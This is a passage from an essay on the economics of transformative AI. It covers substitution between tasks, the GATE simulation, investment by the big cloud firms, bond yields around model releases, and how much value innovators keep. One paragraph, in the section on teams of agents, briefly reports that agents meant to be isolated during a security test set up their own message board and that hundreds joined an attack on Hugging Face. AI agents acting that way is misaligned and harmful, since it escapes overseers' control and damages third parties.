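The exponent ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter. At ρ = 1, tasks add up, so more haircuts can make up for missing surgery. For any ρ above zero, tasks are gross substitutes, and an unlimited supply of a few of them makes output unlimited. Below zero, they are gross complements, and the scarcest tasks limit output, which falls to the level of the single scarcest task as ρ becomes very negative. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ).

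At first, people do one unit of each of the 100 tasks, so output is 1. Then machines learn to do 90 of the tasks in practically unlimited amounts at almost no cost, while people still do one unit of each of the other ten. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the 90 automated tasks add almost nothing to the average. The ten human tasks each contribute 1, so the average over all 100 is about 0.1.

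With strong bottlenecks, say ρ = −2, output can rise to at most 0.1^(−1/2), or about 3.2 times its original level, however good the machines become at their 90 tasks. With weak bottlenecks, say ρ = −0.65, the limit is 0.1^(−1/0.65), or about 35 times.

This assumes that the people who used to do the 90 tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the ten remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as much labour and output rises by a further factor of ten.

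| Substitution parameter ρ | Elasticity | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 35 | 345 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 32 |
| No substitution at all | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The same technology multiplies output by anything from 1 to 100,000. The last few tasks also matter a lot. With ρ = −2 and workers who move, going from 90 to 99 automated tasks multiplies output by a further 32, as much as automating the first 90 did.

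### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

The most startling numbers come from *GATE* (2025), a simulation that the research organisation Epoch AI built to link AI development to the wider economy. In it, spending on chips and research produces computing power, computing power allows AI to do a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, chooses the level of investment to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

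The model's default value of ρ is −0.65, the weak-bottleneck case above. With that value, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, which is about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

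The wage bill helps explain the $25 trillion figure. If full automation would do work worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months is worth about $25 trillion, before counting any growth. Potlogea and Ho give essentially this reason for why the planner moves so fast.

They also say that they do not believe the default results. Growth of 23 percent in 2027, which the default settings produce, is in their view extremely unlikely, and with the IMF expecting 3.1 percent for 2026 it is hard to disagree. They tried three changes to tame the simulation:

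- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

The first change barely affected the planner's initial investment. Adding the second lowered it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or some $16 trillion. With all three in place, growth still reached 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot explain why real investors spend so much less. They conclude that it is hard to defend confidence either for or against explosive growth.

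In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for treating bottlenecks seriously, "very much unlike many discussions by technology leaders". His main criticism was that ρ never changes. An AI that does routine work today makes an experienced engineer more valuable, but a few years later it might supervise or replace her. He thought many of the simulation's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or varied a lot between industries. He also noted that a model with a planner leaves out the distortions of real markets, and that AI companies ignore some of the harm and some of the good they might do.

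The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were blunter in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the Empiricrafting podcast about GATE. They put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They also objected that GATE uses a single number to relate every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus have the same relation as washing someone's hair and cutting it. Nobody knows how to measure that number. They also found the curve that turns computing power into automated tasks largely arbitrary. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because the curve sets the speed of everything else in the model.

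### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma compares assistive AI ("Tool World") with autonomous AI ("Agent World"), using mostly US figures. In Agent World, one AI worker can replace one to ten people, and firms can make as many AI workers as their computers will run. He ran the comparison 1,000 times, with each run covering 2025 to 2045, and drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

Without AI the economy grew by 1.8 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in Tool World and an average of 5.8 percent in Agent World. The mean gap between the two worlds was 3.8 percentage points a year and the median gap was 2.6 points, because a few runs with extreme growth pulled the mean up. Those runs also raised the average difference in output in 2045, when Agent World was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World. At the median growth rates of 4.6 percent for Agent World and 2.0 percent for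 Tool World, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs Tool World did better, because AI workers were inefficient and computers were scarce.

Agent World grows far more slowly than GATE, even though it has no bottlenecks between people and machines because its AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones. Two assumptions explain most of the difference. Sytsma lets the economy spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on computers, while GATE's planner starts at 24 percent. He also allows a thousandfold range for the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing can support. These two quantities, along with the productivity of AI researchers, were the best predictors of the growth gap across his runs.

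In the simulation, growth hardly improved when AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When AI made up more than 90 percent, Agent World was far ahead by 2045, although the report variously gives its lead as more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only a very large number of AI researchers could overcome that in the simulation.

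### Small gains and weak links

The best-known low estimate belongs to Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. The notes to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* describe the method: multiply the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect by the fraction of tasks in those jobs that it could do, and then by the productivity gain on each task. With round numbers chosen for illustration,

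20 percent of jobs × 25 percent of their tasks × 14 percent gain = 0.7 percent

If that gain applied to world output of $128 trillion, it would be worth $0.9 trillion a year, with a present value of about $18 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate. Russell's figure is about 750 times larger.

The arithmetic is sound for a technology that makes a known set of tasks somewhat cheaper. It doesn't allow for AI workers multiplying or the set of tasks expanding, so the result depends on what AI can do at the time of the estimate. Korinek, speaking in the same episode, called the figure a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a *year*, ten times his result. Over a decade that would add about 7 percent to output, with a present value of some $185 trillion.

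Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, accepts that AI will improve very quickly but still expects the large gains to take decades. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth inverting.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested the idea on American history since 1950. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself saves nothing, but the firm gains afterwards because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker today would be about 80 percent more productive than that worker after twenty years. They calculate that if the set of automated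 tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth.

They then run the model forward. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, the equations produce infinite income, but not until around 2060. They describe the draft as preliminary and acknowledge that one input is shaky, because they dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

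Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts faster automation than even his fastest scenario. That scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent.

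### Evidence from programmers and teams of agents

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks now, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

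The gap between 180 and 30 percent fits the weak-link story, since someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. But the result doesn't show how strong the bottlenecks are, because coding is only part of the work behind a release and the size of that part is uncertain. In the formula above, raising coding to 2.8 times its old level lifts output by 30 percent if ρ = −0.65 and coding has a weight of 32 percent, or if ρ = −2 and coding has a weight of 47 percent. Both weights are plausible, but the two cases lead to very different forecasts for a time when AI can do 90 percent of the work. The finding also covers a short period, in which firms have had little time to move people from writing code to whatever work is now scarce.

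The ability to work together may be a scarce skill. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind distinguish an AI system's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their worked example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. Under the formula above with ρ = −1, either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that outperforms the average person can therefore still do worse than a human team with a good mix of skills.

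Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. More colleagues allow a finer division of labour but take up more of everyone's attention, and in the example output per worker peaks at a size of

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Imas and colleagues give human specialists a score of 0.75, at which the best firm size is 6 workers. The best size rises to between 16 and 17 at a score of 0.9, and to 174 at 0.99. At a score of 1 or more there is no best size, and a single AI firm can take over any market that is large enough. Making the AI better at its tasks raises the output of each copy but does not change the best size. Imas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason striking gains in AI ability have changed the economy so little. They stress that the scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

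Imas and colleagues argue that coordination is still poor, citing tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. Those tests date from 2025, so they probably understate what newer systems can do. More recently, in a September 2026 interview, Noam Brown of OpenAI credited coordination between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. But in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board during a security test, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of control, which it was, but it is also some evidence that agents can organise themselves in large numbers.

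### Which assumptions matter most

The speed of automation affects growth more than one might expect from the arguments about ρ. If machines take over 30 percent of tasks and do them at almost no cost, the formula gives a one-off rise in output. The yearly growth this adds depends on how long the change takes.

| Bottlenecks and workers | Growth added per year if it takes 5 years | If it takes 50 years |
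|---|---|---|
| Weak (ρ = −0.65), displaced workers move to other tasks | 19.9 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Weak, displaced workers stay idle | 11.6 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Strong (ρ = −2), displaced workers move to other tasks | 11.3 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Strong, displaced workers stay idle | 3.6 percent | 0.4 percent |

If the change takes fifty years instead of five, growth falls to about a tenth of its rate in every row. Moving from weak to strong bottlenecks cuts growth by less than half if workers find other tasks, and by about two-thirds if they do not. The calculation leaves out the buildings and equipment that extra output needs, so the figures are on the high side, but the result is close to GATE's 20 percent.

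Once AI can do 90 percent of tasks, however, the strength of bottlenecks matters more than the speed of automation. If workers can move between tasks, output rises 345-fold with weak bottlenecks and 32-fold with strong ones, and no plausible difference in timing closes that gap for long. Forecasts for the next ten years therefore depend mostly on how quickly AI takes over tasks, while estimates of the value of full automation depend on the last few tasks it cannot do.

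Investment matters most once machines can do nearly everything, because the size of the workforce then depends on how many AI workers a dollar buys and how many dollars people spend on them. GATE and Agent World differ by a factor of at least two in the share of output that goes to computers, and this difference affects their results more than their opposite assumptions about bottlenecks do.

Economists who disagree about these questions can still use the same model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) has five authors, including Korinek, who has done much of the theory of explosive growth, and Jones, who has done much of the work on weak links. It traces modest, substantial and extreme paths for AI up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The model takes AI's future capabilities as an assumption and calculates the consequences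 for output, wages and unemployment.

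## What investment, share prices and bond yields reveal

Growth models require an assumption about how capable AI will become. Companies and investors also have to guess, but they lose money if they guess badly, so their spending is some evidence of what they expect. Economists call a belief inferred this way a revealed belief. For example, a householder who pays $1,000 a year to insure against a flood that would cost her $50,000 behaves as if the yearly chance of a flood is at least 2 percent. But she may think the chance is lower and pay because she dislikes risk or because her bank requires the insurance.

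*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value because investors have "skin in the game". The amounts invested are large enough to take seriously.

### What the spending implies

Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes its figures for their capital spending from company accounts and forecasts.

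| Year | Spending by the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6 percent |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8 percent |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2 percent |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4 percent |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4 percent |

For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The spending totals are worldwide and include some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. None of the firms has published a plan for 2027, so the economists estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and recent trends.

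Wachter and Wachter infer beliefs about AI from spending by assuming that firms keep investing until the last dollar earns zero profit. They also assume that investors in AI require a return of 15 percent a year and that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. To cover both, the last dollar must bring in 40 cents a year.

In the model, the return on the last dollar spent on equipment depends only on the ratio of productivity to equipment. If AI becomes twice as productive, that dollar earns more than 40 cents until the firms have installed twice as much equipment. The amount of equipment they want therefore rises in proportion to productivity, so their spending can be used to infer how much they think productivity has risen.

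The calculation starts in 2022, when spending of $155 billion just replaced the quarter of the equipment that wore out, so the stock was worth $620 billion. Suppose productivity then multiplies by m. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the firms must replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment in the first year, expand the stock from $620 billion to $620 billion × m, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the other three years. Their total spending in those years is $2,452 billion, so

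155 + (620m − 620) + 465m = 2,452, and so m ≈ 2.7

If AI had become less than 2.7 times as productive, some of the spending would lose money.

Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector at only about 3.1 percent of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold jump in its size adds about 5 percent to GDP. They then suppose a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output afterwards | Extra growth by 2030 |
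|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 8.0 percent | 5.4 points |
| One | 50 percent | 19.0 percent | 19.7 points |
| Two | 25 percent | 38.7 percent | 58.2 points |

This growth is in addition to the economy's normal growth of roughly 19 percent over those seven years. The paper's introduction puts the highest case at about 40 points, but its abstract and table of results both give 58. The higher figure is right, because three jumps together multiply the AI sector's output by about 19.5. That is an increase of 18.5 times its starting level, and 3.1 percent × 18.5 is about 57 points, before a small allowance for later jumps.

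Only the 5.4 points come from the spending data. The larger figures depend on the probabilities of the two possible jumps, which Wachter and Wachter set at 50 percent because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that level. The average gain is then 26 points, but it would be 8.5 points if the chance of a jump were 10 percent in each year.

The result also depends on how long chips and data centres last. If 15 percent of the equipment wears out each year instead of 25 percent, the firms began with a larger stock, and the implied jump is 2.2-fold. Extra growth is then about 5, 15 or 39 points.

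### Fear of falling behind

The firms may be spending partly because they fear losing a race. When the winner takes most of a market, each competitor has reason to build as if it will win, and together they build too much. If five equal firms each built enough data centres to serve two-fifths of the market, total capacity would be twice what the market needs. The zero-profit calculation would then imply that productivity had doubled, even though the technology had not changed.

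Wachter and Wachter themselves raise the objection that a race between firms could inflate spending. They repeat the calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, and find implied jumps from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The result therefore does not come from one reckless company, but the objection still stands, because a race would inflate each firm's own spending too.

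Managers can also be wrong together, as they were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If the expected productivity gains never arrive, Wachter and Wachter write, the building programme will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The estimate can also be too low, because cautious managers invest too little and a firm with monopoly power limits capacity to keep its prices up. In those cases, the same spending would imply a larger jump in productivity.

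Overbuilding would not prove that the technology was worthless, because investors can lose money on something that makes other people richer. American railway companies and their successors eventually abandoned about 63 percent of the track that existed at the 1916 peak, mostly decades after the boom. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

The five firms spent $381 billion in 2025, while the planner in Epoch AI's GATE simulation would have invested $25 trillion. Their executives are investing as if AI will matter far more than Acemoglu's 0.7 percent estimate implies, but far less than it does in GATE.

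### Why bond yields should rise

Government bond prices can also reflect beliefs about AI because they depend on how much people want money in the future, even though the government will repay the same sum whoever wins the AI race. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this makes long-term real interest rates, which exclude inflation, good for forecasting transformative AI.

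Under the Ramsey rule, if people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, which raises rates too. A high real rate could therefore reflect expectations of either a boom or a catastrophe, but a low one is evidence against both. Chow and colleagues say share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

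In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, which is evidence for the theory. Those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. Tests using forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries, and changes in growth expectations after new patents, gave similar results.

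Beliefs about transformative AI can have a surprisingly small effect on bond yields. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that, within thirty years, AI will either end humanity or make everyone so rich that an extra dollar means nothing. In either case, the repayment of a thirty-year bond would be worthless to them, so they will pay 10 percent less for the bond. Over thirty years, that discount adds only 0.35 percentage points to the annual yield. A 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points.

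In May 2026, thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.7 percent, according to Wachter and Wachter. If investors saw a 50 percent chance of one of the extremes, the yield without AI would have to be 0.4 percent, which seems too low. A 10 percent chance is easy to reconcile with 2.7 percent, because nobody knows the yield without AI to within a third of a point.

### Why they fell around model releases

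*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines how US government bond yields changed before and after 30 release dates for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The decline began before the release date, perhaps because outside testers often had early access, and lasted for at least six weeks.

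Thirty events are not many, and a great deal else moved bond prices in those years. Andrews and Farboodi therefore tested in several ways whether the falls could be a coincidence:

- They replaced the release dates with random dates from the same calendar years, 5,000 times, and checked how often the random dates produced changes as large as the real ones.
- They kept the real dates but slid the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another.
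- They ranked the releases by the change in yields and by the change in a public forecast of when general AI will arrive, on the website Metaculus, and checked whether the rankings matched.

They also split the releases by how that forecast changed. Forecasters moved the arrival of general AI closer around the time of 17 releases ("faster") and further away around the time of the other 13 ("slower"). The numbers below are p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI releases had no connection with yields. They allow for the many different bonds in each test, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

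| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates, faster releases | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields, faster releases | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Random dates, slower releases | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, slower releases | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Matching of rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

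The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and mostly weak for the longer one. Dropping any one release barely changes the estimates, so they do not depend heavily on GPT-4, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping two or three can make the estimates statistically insignificant, although yields still fall around the faster releases.

Good news about AI came with lower yields, which is puzzling because the theory of Chow and colleagues predicts higher ones. In the simplest version of that theory, the drop would mean that the average release lowered either investors' expectation of long-run consumption growth, by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points.

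Over 30 releases those changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. To lose 2.93 points, investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93 percent, which amounts to 59 percent over thirty years. It is hard to believe that bond traders thought this before ChatGPT. The fall in expected growth is hardly more plausible, since investors who expected 2 percent growth in 2022 would now expect about 0.5 percent. These totals are also right only if nothing between releases pushed beliefs the other way. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

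One possible explanation for the fall in bond yields around AI model releases is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower, because faster growth brings in more tax. Wachter and Wachter calculate that an extra 2 percentage points of growth a year would cut US debt from about 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent over thirty years, which might lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if this were the reason, showed no clear pattern around the releases.

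Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of what they gain. They then buy bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. Or bond buyers may expect AI to make them poorer even as the economy grows, and so want to save more. Either could be true while investors as a whole expect faster growth.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around the slower releases, as they should have. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. They point to another Metaculus question, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. On average, its probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 around the faster ones. Most of those changes date from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were almost certain of the answer after that.

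Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that only their makers can run or change them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make a sample of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly ten around the open ones. Across all the releases together, the change is close to zero.

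The rise around open releases is the less certain part of this result, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date of general AI closer and those that pushed it back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi find that this difference matters most. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, two makers of open models, yields still fell around releases that brought the date closer, but less clearly.

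If the opposite movements are real, they are hard to explain by what the models can do, since open and closed models use similar technology. The models differ much more in who can profit from them. Björkegren mentions this difference as one explanation among several, and it fits two theories of asset prices in which ownership matters as much as technology.

### AI shares as insurance

AI shares are expensive, and the usual explanation is that investors expect large profits. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, offers another: people buy them as insurance against losing their income to AI. (Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, specified the model, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.)

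In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. When it happens, the world's consumption rises by 50 percent but ordinary investors' share of it halves, so their consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The gains go to owners of AI companies that ordinary investors cannot buy a stake in, because the companies are private or do not exist yet. The best ordinary investors can do is buy publicly traded AI shares, whose dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20 percent.

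Those extra dividends arrive when investors need them most. Chen assumes a curvature of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth 3.2 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. With a 1 percent yearly chance of the leap, investors in the model pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. With a 0.1 percent chance, they pay 10.4 and 9.8 times.

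Chen's formulas also show how prices would change if the gains were divided differently. The interest rates in this table are not in the paper, but they follow from the same assumptions.

| Yearly chance of the leap | What happens to ordinary investors | AI shares (multiple of dividend) | Other shares | Safe interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.8 percent |
| 1 percent | Their share of consumption halves | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 percent |
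| 1 percent | It halves, but a 20 percent tax on the winners compensates them | 11.8 | 9.7 | 12.8 percent |
| 1 percent | They keep their full share | 9.1 | 8.8 | 13.7 percent |

The curvature of 4 makes the interest rates unrealistically high, so only the differences between them mean much. The technology and the dividends are the same in the last three rows, yet the price of an AI share ranges from 9 to 26 times its dividend, and it is highest when ordinary investors expect to be worst off. A high price can therefore reflect fear rather than an expectation of general prosperity.

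The prospect of transformative AI raises the safe interest rate if investors expect to share in the gains, as Chow and colleagues predict. If investors expect to lose out, they want to save more and the rate falls. Andrews and Farboodi observed such a fall around model releases.

Chen's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the yearly chance of such a leap or how much income it would take from investors. Real AI companies have also raised their earnings quickly, which justifies part of their share price even if investors don't value the shares as insurance. The theory would be easier to test if AI shares jumped when new models came out, but Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and chip maker Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around 30 model releases than around random dates.

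### A race to own the machines

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates, again because of an assumption about ownership. In this model, AI eventually takes over all human work, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the basic version, the share is proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more.

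Every household then has a reason to become richer than the rest before transformative AI arrives. They all save heavily, so none gains on the others. A household that lends its money instead of buying machines gives up part of its claim on future AI labour, so it demands a high interest rate. The one-year rate reaches 9.9 percent if people's expectations follow the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and 16.3 percent if they follow Metaculus, which had an earlier arrival date. Without this competition, the rate is about 3 percent in both cases.

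Most of that increase comes from having a race at all. With the Metaculus dates, the rate rises only from 16.3 to 18.5 percent if the rich get a share of AI labour much larger than their share of wealth.

Households in the model initially save about 80 percent of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The model's thirty-year rate is a little over 12 percent, while inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.7 percent in May 2026. Investors are not behaving like these households, but the yield alone is not enough to tell why. They may expect transformative AI later than the forecasters do, or they may doubt that wealth on a particular day will determine who owns the machines. Some may expect governments to share out the gains.

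According to Andrews and Farboodi, the same economist has since built a model in which AI *lowers* interest rates while the economy grows faster. In it, the gains go to holders of risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds grow poorer. The two models differ on the direction of interest rates mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who will own AI and how they will come to own it.

### What a fall in share prices would show

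A very small change in investors' opinions can cause a large fall in share prices, so a sharp fall would not necessarily mean that they had stopped believing in transformative AI. A growing income is worth C/(r − g), where C is the yearly income, r is the discount rate and g is the expected growth rate. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about 94 times their yearly dividends, so the gap between r and g was only 1.06 percentage points. Prices would fall by 12 percent if the gap widened to 1.2 points, which would happen if investors expected dividends to grow by 0.14 points a year less or wanted a return that much higher. A change of 0.35 points would cut prices by a quarter.

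Wachter and Wachter use the same formula to estimate the chance of further jumps in AI after 2030. They assume that investors want a real return of about 8 percent, so dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. For 2.7-fold jumps to produce that growth, the chance of a jump must be about 4 percent a year. If investors wanted only 6 percent, the chance would be about 3 percent. Both estimates attribute all dividend growth to AI and ignore the cash that companies pay out through share buybacks, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

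AI shares could also fall for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Higher interest rates on loans for data centres, or a price war between AI companies, would cut those companies' profits even if their systems remained just as useful. In Chen's model, AI shares would also fall if investors came to expect more redistribution, because they would have less need for the insurance those shares provide.

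A fall in share prices would still mean that investors had become less confident about profits or more nervous about risk, and it could also change the investment figures. If raising money becomes harder and the five companies hold their 2027 spending at the 2026 level, the implied jump in productivity drops from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold, and the extra growth in the scenario with no further jumps falls from about 5 points to about 4.

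## How much of the value AI developers can keep

An AI developer can charge a customer no more than the cost of the customer's next best option plus the extra value its own model provides. Suppose the best model on the market saves a law firm $1,000 on a contract review, while a free model saves it $950 but costs $5 to run. The firm will pay at most $55 for the best model, which is the $5 it would have spent running the free one plus the extra $50 saved. At that price, if the best model also costs $5 to run, the developer makes $50 and the firm keeps $945. If a second developer then builds an equally good model, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $5, leaving them almost no profit even though the technology still saves $1,000 per contract.

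### Two percent

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (Nordhaus, 2005) gives the best-known estimate of how much innovators keep of the value they create. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a firm earns by innovating. When productivity rises, profits should rise if innovators keep most of the gains, and prices should fall if they keep little. Nordhaus modeled this relationship and applied the model to the American nonfarm economy and its major industries from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations and that customers got nearly all the rest.

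The estimate is so low because innovators took only about 7 percent of the gain at the start, and Nordhaus judged that this profit then faded by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. The formula for the value of a growing income, C/(r − g), also works for a shrinking one if g is negative. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an invention that saves $100 a year forever is worth $2,000, while a profit that starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20 percent a year is worth 7 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = $28, or 1.4 percent of the total. At a 10 percent discount rate, the share is 2.3 percent.

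The fading of profit matters as much as the low starting share. Even an inventor who initially kept the whole $100 would end up with only a fifth of the value if the profit then faded at that rate.

The "alchemist fallacy" in the title is the mistaken belief that someone who found a cheap way to make gold could sell unlimited amounts at the old price. Nordhaus blamed this belief for the 1990s bubble in technology shares. The two percent figure is an average across the whole economy over half a century, but some inventors keep a far larger share than others.

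### Who owns the scarce part

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why customers and imitators often gain more from an invention than the firm that made it. A later version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the case of the CAT scanner. The British company EMI, better known for records, brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. The scanner was a great advance in radiology, but hospitals needed training and servicing to use it, and EMI was slow to see how much that mattered. General Electric and a rival called Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another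 company.

In Teece's account, profit depends first on how easy the invention is to copy. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup recipe secret, but anyone can use a published algorithm. Profit also depends on who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to make and sell the product. Some of these are easy to find, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, while others are specialised and scarce. If the invention is easy to copy and a few firms control a scarce asset needed to make or sell it, "all of the profits from the innovation could conceivably accrue to those firms".

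AI developers can only partly prevent rivals from copying their models. The leading developers keep their best models' weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own computers. But rivals can observe what the models do and train on their answers, a practice called distillation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who do this, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

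Chips are the most obvious scarce asset. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wells Fargo estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A high market share does not prove that a supplier can charge whatever it likes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also come from efficient firms winning customers. Another scarce asset is access to customers. In 2025 the big cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue and charged fees of about 16 percent on those sales.

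### From the price back to the sales

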